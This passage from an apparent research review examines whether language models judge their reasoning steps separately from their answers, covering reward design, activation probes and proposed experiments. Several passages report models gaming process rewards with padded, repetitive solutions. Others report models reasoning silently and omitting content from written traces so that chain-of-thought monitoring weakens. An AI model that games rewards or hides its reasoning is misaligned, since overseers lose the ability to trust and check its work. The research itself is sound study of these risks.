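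Outcome rewards can still favour sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analysed a common method that compares each reward with the average for the same problem and divides the difference by the standard deviation, σ. As before, let s be the probability of sound reasoning, and a and b the chances of a right answer with sound and unsound reasoning. With many attempts and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average results are

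sound reasoning: (1 − s)(a − b) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(a − b) / σ

If a is greater than b, training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely. For the student with s = 0.2, a = 0.98 and b = 0.3, sound attempts average +1.10 and unsound ones −0.27. But every attempt that reaches the right answer gets +1.14, even if its reasoning is unsound. Training can therefore discourage unsound reasoning in general while encouraging particular shortcuts that usually work, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

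The argument also assumes that the answer depends on the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting traces short and measuring how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with outcome rewards. The trace's influence on the answer fell in 19 tasks and ended close to zero in 18. Where the trace had little influence and did little to help another model find the answer, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. In such tasks a and b should be nearly equal, so outcome rewards do little to improve the steps.

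Studies disagree on whether training makes flawed reasoning less common among a model's right answers. As Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of its right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. Ye and colleagues found flaws in 8% of a 7-billion-parameter model's right answers after training, compared with 26% before, though they may have used different problems for the two figures. But when Ding and colleagues trained the same base model, the share with flaws stayed near 30% throughout. The studies used different judges and training problems, which may explain the disagreement.

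Training that rewards right answers could also lead a model to merge its judgment of its reasoning with its confidence in the answer. Recognising unsound reasoning benefits the model only if this helps it reach the right answer, so it gains nothing from keeping track of unsound reasoning that leads to a right answer anyway. Sun and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains their results, but they did not compare models trained in different ways.

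*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support, reporting that models trained with outcome rewards often accept invalid proofs. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This shows that models can learn to produce reasoning without learning to judge it, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards are the cause.

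### Rewards for sound steps

The main alternative is a process reward, which depends on the steps and usually comes from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. Sun and colleagues found that these models also miss flawed reasoning more often when the answer is right. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 68% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. It scored the flawed solutions it accepted as high as sound ones. In Mang and colleagues' tests, another process reward model was worse at finding flawed solutions with right answers than a general model given a list of flaws to look for.

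One possible reason is how developers label the training data. To avoid paying people to check every step, they often have a model continue the solution from each step several times, and score the step by how many continuations reach the right answer. In Henry's solution, almost every continuation from the unexplained "25 miles" would reach the right answer, so the step would score close to 1. A process reward learned from such labels therefore partly measures whether the final answer is right. Process reward models may also give too little weight to earlier steps, and so accept a step that is correct in itself but doesn't follow from them.

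Models can also learn to exploit process rewards. When Ye and colleagues added the average step score to the outcome reward, models wrote long, repetitive solutions that raised the average, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.3%. When they instead used step scores only to choose which attempts to train on, accuracy rose to 51.7%, and 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% under outcome rewards alone.

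Ding and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, most attempts fail and the average reward is negative, so a flawed solution with the right answer scores above average. Once most attempts succeed, it scores below average, and training begins to discourage it. This reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

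Mang and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions against a list of criteria written for each problem. Using these scores as the reward reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, possibly because the solutions were more detailed and so had more places for small mistakes.

These rewards all depend on how well a model produces reasoning. Shao and colleagues also rewarded a model for judging its own work accurately. The model wrote a proof and an assessment of it, and a verifier scored the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. If both were in the required format, the reward was

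0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the assessment

A model that wrote a worthless proof received a reward of 0.24 if it scored the proof 0 and gave good reasons for that score, and no reward if it gave the proof full marks.

The quality term addresses a problem Shao and colleagues had found in the verifier. When they rewarded it only for the right score, it could invent flaws in the proof and still earn full reward, reaching a right answer through flawed reasoning. Training it to justify its criticisms raised their average quality from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its scores.

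The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs of problems it could not fully solve. Training can therefore improve a model's judgment of its own reasoning. But these proofs were judged only on their reasoning, with no separate reward for a final answer, so the results don't show whether the model would notice a flaw in a solution that reached the right answer.

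## What a model registers about its own reasoning as it proceeds

While writing a solution, a model often stops, writes "Wait" and goes back over its work, even though it can't yet see the whole argument and answer as it could when grading a finished solution. Its activations may therefore carry some signal of how the reasoning is going. Researchers have looked for this signal by training probes on activations from different points in a trace.

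### Right and wrong answers along the way

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations show which of the answers it proposes while reasoning are right. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" began a new attempt, and had another model mark the answer in each part as right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier, often a linear one, on the activations at the end of each part.

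The probes' AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems. The probes worked less well on unfamiliar material. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on primary-school maths scored 0.80 on harder maths but 0.56 on logic problems. Even a probe trained on logic scored 0.67 on those problems.

Probes could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. The probes were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through an attempt and 79% accurate at the end. The early predictions may largely reflect how hard the problem is. Still, stopping a model once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of its tokens without making its answers less accurate.

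These probes learned from right and wrong answers, so they estimate confidence in the result. Finding where the reasoning fails requires labels for the individual steps.

### Recoverable prefixes

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, labelled steps in a model's reasoning by whether the model could still reach the right answer from there. The problem plus the trace up to a given step is called a prefix, and a prefix is recoverable if the model can still get the answer right. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 35,854 hard maths problems.

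To estimate this, the researchers usually generated eight continuations of each prefix and scored it by the share that reached the right answer, as developers do for process rewards. They treated a prefix as unrecoverable if this share was at most 10% at that point and at every later point they tested.

Suppose a trace ends in a wrong answer, and the researchers run eight continuations from each of steps 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The numbers that succeed are 6, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0, respectively. We can call step 8 the failing step, because no continuation succeeds from there or from step 10. Step 4 doesn't qualify, even though all eight of its continuations fail, because three succeed from step 6.

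This method divides wrong traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, the model has almost no chance even at the start.
- In a near miss, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested, but gave a wrong answer.
- In a trace lost midway, the model had a chance at first and lost it at a failing step.

The researchers then trained probes with three kinds of supervision.

| What the probe learned to predict | Source of the labels |
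|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | One label for the whole trace, applied to every step |
| The chance of success from each prefix | The share of continuations that succeeded |
| The failing step | The point where that share fell to 10% or less for good |

### How well probes find the failing step

The probe trained on final answers separated right traces from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78. The activations therefore improved on the text features, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement.

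This probe was worst at detecting traces that had gone wrong at a particular step. In the larger model, it gave 81% of these traces at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses. This may be because a model that reasons consistently from a mistake produces much the same activations as one that is on the right track. There was some sign of the failing step in the larger model, where the probe's estimate was lower at that step than at others about as far through the trace. The researchers found no such difference in the smaller model.

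Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes for locating the failing step with a rule that ignores the activations and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. Failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through, so the rule does fairly well. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of traces. The probe trained on failing steps did so in 46.3%, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, probes trained on the chance of success scored 40.5% and 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule.

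This is weak evidence that the models lack the information. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training setups. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success from a prefix is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time. For many steps, the researchers read the activations slightly before the step ended, so they may have missed a signal that appeared only at the end.

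What a probe finds also depends on how researchers train it. A probe trained partly on whether continuations succeeded ranked near misses above traces that went wrong midway, while a probe trained on final answers ranked them in the opposite order. Both probes read the same activations, so neither ranking can count as the model's own view of its reasoning.

### Soundness so far and the chance of success

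Even a perfect probe of this kind would not measure whether the reasoning is sound. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a probe trained on final answers learns the average chance of success given the activations it reads. The continuation labels measure the same chance directly. A continuation counts as a success if its answer is right, even if its argument is invalid.

Consider a model that has to add up the first 50 odd numbers. The answer is 2,500, and it could begin in either of these ways:

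- It notes that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and concludes that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Three cases don't prove a rule, so the step is unsound. But the rule happens to be true, and nearly every continuation will square 50 and get the right answer.
- It adds the numbers one at a time: 1 + 3 = 4, 4 + 5 = 9, 9 + 7 = 16. Every step is sound, but 46 additions remain. If the model continues this way and gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of success is 0.95⁴⁶, or about 9%.

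Under the researchers' threshold, the sound beginning counts as unrecoverable and the unsound one as safe. A probe that perfectly tracked the chance of success would therefore rate the unsound beginning above the sound one.

The two measures often agree: if a model sets up a problem correctly and then gets a sign wrong, the step is unsound and the chance of success usually collapses. But the model may correct the sign later, in which case the step was still unsound but the trace was recoverable. Subhnil and colleagues chose their definition partly for this reason, since a checker that looks for the first invalid step may pick one that did no lasting harm. Their results therefore show how well probes detect a collapse in the chance of success, but not how well they could detect unsound steps.

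### Detecting and correcting an answer

A model can also look back at an answer it has already given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions in three stages:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing the most probable next token, and states its confidence.
2. It sees its answer again and says whether it is correct.
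3. It gives a second answer.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at first and 79.2% on the second attempt. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. These figures imply that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, particularly implausible ones. This may be because the wrong answers it produces itself are the ones it rates as plausible.

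The answer's log-probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the newline after the answer, where earlier work had found a stored confidence signal, was much better than either (0.96, or 0.89 in another analysis). In a patching test like the earlier one, disrupting the answer and then restoring the newline's activations recovered about 74% of the model's ability to detect errors. Disrupting only the newline had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carried much the same information.

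The high AUROCs are for predicting the model's verdict, not whether the answer is wrong. A signal of readiness to stand by an answer would also predict the verdict, but it would less easily explain why probes can predict which revised answers are right. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Stated confidence was near chance at predicting which ones (0.52), and the newline probe did slightly better (0.61). A similar probe in Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.77. The activations seem to contain some information about whether the model can find a better answer, even after the researchers allowed for how likely it was to know the answer already.

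Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a second-order system. They compare the way it evaluates an answer to the way a person who can't recall a name can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. They argue that a first-order system has no basis for rejecting its chosen answer, because that answer is always the most probable one.

That argument is too strong, because choosing the most probable token at each point doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.4 and "Paris" 0.35. If "New" leads to "York" or "Delhi" with equal probability, the model will name a city with an overall probability of 0.2, even though "Paris" had 0.35. A model could therefore correct some errors using its original probabilities. It could also gain new evidence by processing the question a second time, as in the postdecisional account of how people notice errors. The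 results show that an evaluation after the answer can contradict it, but not that a separate evaluator is responsible.

They also concern answers, since the researchers chose trivia because it involves no reasoning to revisit. The researchers suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but did not test this. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did study checking within a trace. They trained a model on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and found that disabling as few as three attention heads (parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens) could stop it verifying its attempts. But the model can verify an attempt in this game by comparing the result with the target, without judging the steps that led to it.

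### Trace length as a cue

A much simpler signal, the length of the reasoning trace, also predicts whether a model is right. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that shorter traces more often led to right answers. Across six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence, with average AUROCs within 0.02 or 0.03 of each other. For the larger models, putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave better predictions than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

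Much of the effect seems to come from words where the trace could have gone in several directions, such as "maybe" and "wait". In one model, counting how often one such word appeared, with the word chosen separately for each set of questions, worked almost as well as measuring the whole trace (0.724 against 0.728 on average).

Harder problems need longer traces and produce more errors, but length still predicted correctness among problems of similar difficulty. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small models attempted the same problems ten times each, and their wrong attempts were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their right ones. A common training method spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its length, and so penalizes long wrong answers less. To check whether this explained the pattern, Devic and colleagues also trained a model without this feature, and length remained informative.

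Some researchers concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On one set of maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in others. Length also transferred worse to new kinds of problem than any other signal in the study, losing between 0.08 and 0.22.

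People similarly trust answers that came quickly, even when speed doesn't predict accuracy. For models, most of this evidence shows that an outside observer can use the length of the reasoning to predict whether the answer is right, but not that the model's own confidence depends on that length.

Trace length is a poor substitute for checking the steps. In the example of the odd numbers, the unsound generalisation gives the shortest trace and the sound additions give the longest. A model that judged shorter traces to be sounder would therefore approve the flawed reasoning, although its judgments might look quite accurate on ordinary problems.

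### Irrelevant text and higher confidence

The length of a reasoning trace can change for reasons unrelated to the problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange, or together with a second problem. The added text usually shortened the reasoning, by up to 74%. With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer tokens on olympiad-level maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

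Most of the lost text was checking done after the first proposed answer. In Qwen3-32B, the Shakespeare passage shortened the part of the trace before that answer by 12% and the part after it by 36%. The traces mentioned the passage only briefly, calling it irrelevant.

Rodionov and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed to test whether the passage also affected confidence. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written when given only the problem, removed the last 64 tokens of each, and asked the model to rate its confidence. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of these traces, and to 90.4% of them when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. For traces that the model had originally written with the passage present, the figure rose from 41.2% to 85.4%.

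The steps were identical in both conditions, so their soundness can't explain the difference. Researchers use the same kind of evidence to identify misleading cues in people. But the passage may only have made the model more likely to use the top of the scale. The share of top ratings doesn't show whether the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Other results suggest that the irrelevant passage also made the models worse at checking their reasoning. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to traces written with the passage in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the passage stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they removed it. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the passage and to 69.3% without it.

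### Reasoning that is not written down

All this work on traces assumes that the written steps are a reasonable record of the reasoning. But a trace can omit or misstate the computation, so a step can look unsound when the computation behind it was reliable, or sound when the computation took a shortcut.

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also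 better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

The trend may continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a written trace is better in models that predict text better after their initial training, and in models with certain changes to their architecture.

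When a model writes no steps, researchers can still probe its activations, but they can label only its answer as right or wrong, because there are no steps to label as sound or unsound.

Unwritten reasoning also complicates the continuation method, because a model continuing from a prefix can use what it works out silently as well as the written steps. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may reach the right answer from almost any prefix, however bad the written argument. As models improve, the chance of success may therefore become a weaker indicator of whether the written steps are sound.

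## Behavioural experiments that could separate the two judgments

Behavioural experiments can test more directly whether a model judges its steps separately from its answer. Researchers change the steps or the answer of a solution, ask the model to rate each, and see which ratings change. Probes trained on whether answers are right, or on the chance of reaching a right answer, can't show whether the two judgments are separate.

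### Building all four combinations

The design crosses sound and flawed reasoning with right and wrong answers, as in the four versions of Ana's calculation. If all four combinations are equally common, a model can't tell whether the reasoning is sound just by checking the answer. Researchers can label each solution's reasoning and answer separately, as in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025).

Researchers have made flawed solutions with right answers in several ways. Sun and colleagues damaged sound solutions. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) replaced the final answer of a wrong solution with the right one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) told a model to answer correctly but give a wrong explanation. Each method can introduce its own clue that a solution is flawed. A replaced answer, for example, may not match the line above it, and a model could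 notice that mismatch without checking the rest of the solution. Mixing the methods makes such clues less useful.

Sound reasoning with a wrong answer is the combination most often missing. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) describes wrong solutions that stay logical until a late mistake, but that mistake is a flaw in the reasoning.

Supplying a false premise is one way to create the missing combination. Suppose a solver must rely on a leaflet to work out how many legs seven spiders have. Spiders have eight legs, so the right answer is 56, but some copies of the leaflet give the number per spider as six.

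| | Solver answers 56 | Solver answers 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet says eight legs | Sound and right: 7 × 8 = 56 | Flawed and wrong: 7 × 8 = 42 |
| Leaflet says six legs | Flawed and right: 7 × 6 = 56 | Sound and wrong: 7 × 6 = 42 |

The model has to check whether the answer follows from the leaflet, because neither one alone shows whether the reasoning is sound.

Sound reasoning can also reach a wrong answer when the data are misleading. Suppose a jar is equally likely to contain 70% red balls and 30% blue, or the reverse. Someone draws ten balls, putting each one back, and gets six red and four blue. A solver who reasons soundly compares how likely each jar is to produce this sample. The odds are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of the mostly red jar, a probability of 84%, so the solver answers "mostly red". A solver who reasons badly gives the same answer because the first ball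 was red. Both are right if the jar is mostly red and wrong if it is mostly blue, so researchers can change the outcome without changing the reasoning.

The simplest way to pair sound reasoning with a wrong answer is to miscopy the final line. For example, the working reaches 21, but the solver writes 12 as the answer. Copying is arguably a reasoning step too, so the question about the reasoning has to exclude the final line.

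In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) used chance outcomes to produce all four combinations of good or bad decision and success or failure. In each of 256 invented tasks, a scripted agent chose between two tools. A log showed that one had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki then assigned success or failure to the run. Choosing the more reliable tool counted as a good decision even when the run failed.

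### Asking about the steps and the answer

The model should rate the steps and the answer in separate sessions, because after rating one at 90% it may simply repeat that number for the other. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, similarly used separate prompts for answering and self-assessment. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which people rated ten decisions, then rated them again a week later with different outcomes. The researchers measured outcome bias by how much the ratings changed. A model needs no such delay if the new session contains nothing from the old one.

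The wording matters as well. One prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* asked for a single "yes" or "no" on whether a response had both the correct answer and correct reasoning. A "no" could mean that either was wrong. Clearer questions might be:

- Process judgment: "Given only what the solver knew, how likely is it that every step before the final line follows from the problem and the earlier steps?"
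- Result confidence: "How likely is it that the final answer is true, however the solver reached it?"

Both questions should use the same scale, since different scales could produce different ratings. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with another scale, because a scale's design can affect a model's ratings. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studies this effect. They should also present the same solution sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as another solver's, since models tend to favour answers presented as their own.

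Reasoning models pose a further problem. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that these models try to solve a maths problem when asked how confident they are about it. Their confidence in the result then depends on a new attempt rather than on how they judge the old one. The jar problem limits this effect, because solving it again gives a probability of 84% but doesn't reveal what is in the jar. For other problems, researchers can compare ratings with and without written reasoning.

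### Two measures of leakage

If the two judgments are separate, changing the answer shouldn't affect the process judgment, and changing the steps shouldn't affect result confidence. Let P be the average process judgment and C the average result confidence for each combination, so that P(sound, wrong) is the average process judgment of sound solutions with wrong answers. Then

answer leakage = ½ × [(P(sound, right) − P(sound, wrong)) + (P(flawed, right) − P(flawed, wrong))]

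step leakage = ½ × [(C(sound, right) − C(flawed, right)) + (C(sound, wrong) − C(flawed, wrong))]

The table gives invented ratings, in percent, for two imaginary models. One has a single signal of overall quality and adds five points to it when asked about the answer. The other has separate signals for the steps and the answer.

| | One signal: process | One signal: result | Two signals: process | Two signals: result |
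|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Sound, wrong | 40 | 45 | 85 | 15 |
| Flawed, right | 70 | 75 | 30 | 85 |
| Flawed, wrong | 20 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The one-signal model has an answer leakage of 50 points and a step leakage of 20 points. The two-signal model has an answer leakage of 5 points and a step leakage of 10 points. The two models would look much the same on ordinary schoolwork, where most solutions are either sound and right or flawed and wrong.

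Answer leakage can be a fair inference when a model can't check every step, and so can step leakage when the model doesn't know the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) point out in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that good steps can be a useful sign of a right answer. Researchers should therefore measure answer leakage on solutions the model judges accurately when the final line is hidden, and step leakage on questions it can answer without seeing any steps.

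In the same study, Tu and colleagues found clear step leakage. They asked models whether answers to factual questions were correct, and inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The statements were no evidence against the answers, although a model might reasonably take them as a sign that the solver was unreliable.

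Nakayashiki's experiment measured how chance outcomes affect later decisions. A model wrote a lesson from each scripted run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool. When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse one in an average of 11.6% of runs if they had read the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant note. The effect was more than four times as large when the log didn't say that failures were independent. A failure might then have signalled a continuing fault, so avoiding the tool was not clearly an error. An experiment on process judgments should likewise tell the model that the outcome was due to chance.

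Nakayashiki also told the models to judge whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome". This lowered the rate to 7.5%, so careful wording may reduce leakage without removing it.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

A low correlation between a language model's ratings of reasoning and answers would not show that it judges the two separately, because a single signal can also produce one if the ratings are noisy. Suppose each rating is the same signal plus its own random noise, and the noise has twice the standard deviation of the signal. The correlation between the ratings is then 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2, close to the 0.21 correlation between the average ratings of the two-signal model in the table.

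A double dissociation, in which one change affects only the process judgment and another affects only result confidence, is stronger evidence. Random noise averages out over many solutions, so it is unlikely to create this pattern in a large experiment, but in a small one it can make a real effect look absent. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 200 independent solutions of each kind would give each leakage measure a standard error of about 1.8 points. Researchers should also show that an apparently absent effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. In Nakayashiki's study, five of the 11 models had effects below such a limit, though two of those five still showed a small effect.

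Floor and ceiling effects can produce an apparent double dissociation even when a single signal drives both judgments. Suppose the signal runs from 0 to 10, process judgments stay at 0% until it passes 5, and result confidence reaches 100% by that point. Raising the signal from 6 to 8 changes only the process judgment, and raising it from 2 to 4 changes only result confidence.

A reversal is harder to explain with a single signal. The two-signal model gives sound solutions with wrong answers a higher process judgment than flawed solutions with right answers (85 against 30), but lower result confidence (15 against 85). If both ratings rise with the same signal, that signal would have to be both higher and lower in the first group than in the second, which is impossible whatever the ratings' floors and ceilings. A single signal could still make the average ratings reverse if it varied more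 in one group than in the other, so researchers should check that the medians reverse too.

Such a reversal would show that a model can make two different judgments of a finished solution when asked, but not that it keeps track of both while it reasons.

### Changing the cues

Researchers can adapt the cue experiments on people to a model's solutions. The table shows how an accurate judge should respond to five changes.

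| Change to the solution | Process judgment | Result confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the steps in clumsy sentences with the same meaning | Same | Same |
| Replace familiar objects with invented words | Same | Same |
| Lengthen the trace with correct but unnecessary checks | Same | Same |
| Put a step before one that it depends on | Lower | Same |
| Say that a reliable source confirms the answer | Same | Higher |

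If a model has only one signal, its two ratings should rise or fall together after every change, unless one is already at the top or bottom of its scale. If it has two accurate signals, the last two changes should produce a double dissociation. If it judges by surface cues, such as ease of reading, its ratings should respond to the first three changes, which don't affect the reasoning or the answer.

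The first three changes can't show how many signals the model has. If clumsy wording lowers both ratings, the model might have one signal, or two with the same bias.

An experiment that changes the order of the steps needs a control, because an unusual order may be harder to read even when it is logically acceptable. If a solution calculates the cost of apples and then the cost of pears before adding them, swapping the first two steps does no harm, but putting the total first does. A model that evaluates the reasoning should penalise the second change much more than the first.

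Researchers who tell the model that an answer is correct should use reasoning whose every step it can check, so that the confirmation adds no evidence about the reasoning. If the model still rates the reasoning higher afterwards, the answer has influenced that rating.

Both ratings could also reflect the model's readiness to stand by a solution, which Kumaran's residual analysis suggests is part of stated confidence. Researchers could test this by varying the penalty for submitting a bad solution. If the ratings don't reflect this readiness, varying the penalty should change how readily the model submits the solution without changing either rating.

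### Choosing what to check

Some tests don't ask for ratings at all. Suppose a solution earns one point for sound steps and one for a right answer, and the model can use one form of help before submitting it. An expert can repair the steps without changing the answer, or a reliable source can supply the right answer without changing the steps. If p is the model's process judgment and r its result confidence, both as probabilities, the expected gains are

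gain from rechecking the steps = 1 − p

gain from an independent answer = 1 − r

The model should therefore recheck the steps when p is lower than r. With the invented ratings, the two-signal model would gain 0.70 points by rechecking a flawed solution with a right answer, but only 0.15 by seeking another answer. For a sound solution with a wrong answer, it would gain 0.15 points by rechecking and 0.85 by seeking another answer.

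But a one-signal model could make the right choices by following a simple rule, such as seeking another answer whenever the solution seems poor overall. To rule this out, researchers could ask the model to rate each solution overall in a separate session, then compare pairs with the same rating. If the model rechecks the steps of one solution and seeks an independent answer for the other, it must be using more than overall quality.

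### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, introduced another test that needs no ratings. (This is not the psychologist who proposed the Diminishing Criterion Model.) The Delegate Game borrows from experiments in which animals can decline a difficult trial:

1. The model answers a set of questions, which provides a baseline.
2. In the game, it first sees 50 other questions, with feedback on whether a simulated teammate got each one right.
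3. For each question from the baseline set, it either answers or delegates to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

A model that can tell which questions it can answer should delegate the others. But it could also decide based on how hard a question looks, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

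Seventeen models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, played the game with science and factual questions. After these controls, the correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3. For the models that also provided probabilities for the answer options, the correlation between certainty at baseline and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5. Surface features often predicted the decision as well or better, but nearly 30% of the features that predicted it did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on them.

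Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. So most of the models had some usable information about which questions they could answer, but they seldom used it well.

The game still had an advantage over asking models for their confidence. In most cases, delegation tracked the models' baseline uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did, and it tracked surface features less closely. But the model chooses between answering and delegating in a single step, so it might choose an answer it strongly favours without assessing it. When Ackerman had models decide whether to delegate before answering, the effect was smaller but generally remained.

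Poor results can also come from a bad threshold, since a model may distinguish hard questions from easy ones but delegate too many or too few. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, tried to separate this ability from the threshold by correlating the model's decisions to answer or delegate with whether it had been right at baseline. This helps, but doesn't remove the effect of the threshold. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and answers only the 30 it is surest of, all correctly. Its ranking of the questions shows no mistakes, but the correlation is only 0.53 because it delegates 30 others it would have got right.

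*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, tested whether delegation and stated confidence draw on the same information. Researchers trained the model on the Delegate Game, using only labels for whether to answer or delegate. After training, its stated confidence matched its uncertainty about the answer more closely, though it was never trained to state confidence. Intervening on the model's activations changed its stated confidence but left its accuracy mostly intact. These results support the view that stated confidence and delegation share a signal about the answer, and that training makes this signal easier for the model to use.

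Researchers should use the same kind of rating before and after training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure came from the models' stated confidence and the second from a linear probe. The increase therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

The Delegate Game tests confidence in the result, because only the answer earns points. It could also test judgments of the reasoning if the model saw a complete solution and decided whether to submit it or hand it to a teammate. In one version a right answer would earn a point, and in the other sound steps would. A model that judges the two separately should hand over the solver's "7 × 6 = 42" in the first version and submit it in the second, and do the opposite with "7 × 6 = 56". A model with a single signal for both might submit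 more solutions in one version than in the other, but it couldn't reverse its preference between these two solutions.

### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

One model's confidence ratings can have a higher AUROC than another's simply because the model is better at the task. Suppose two models classify solutions as sound or flawed, and both use all their evidence when they rate their confidence in each verdict. If the evidence follows bell curves and one model is right 69% of the time and the other, with better evidence, 84%, their confidence will separate right verdicts from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.80.

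Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"). It builds on d′, the distance in standard deviations between sound and flawed solutions in the earlier comparison of people's and models' grading:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

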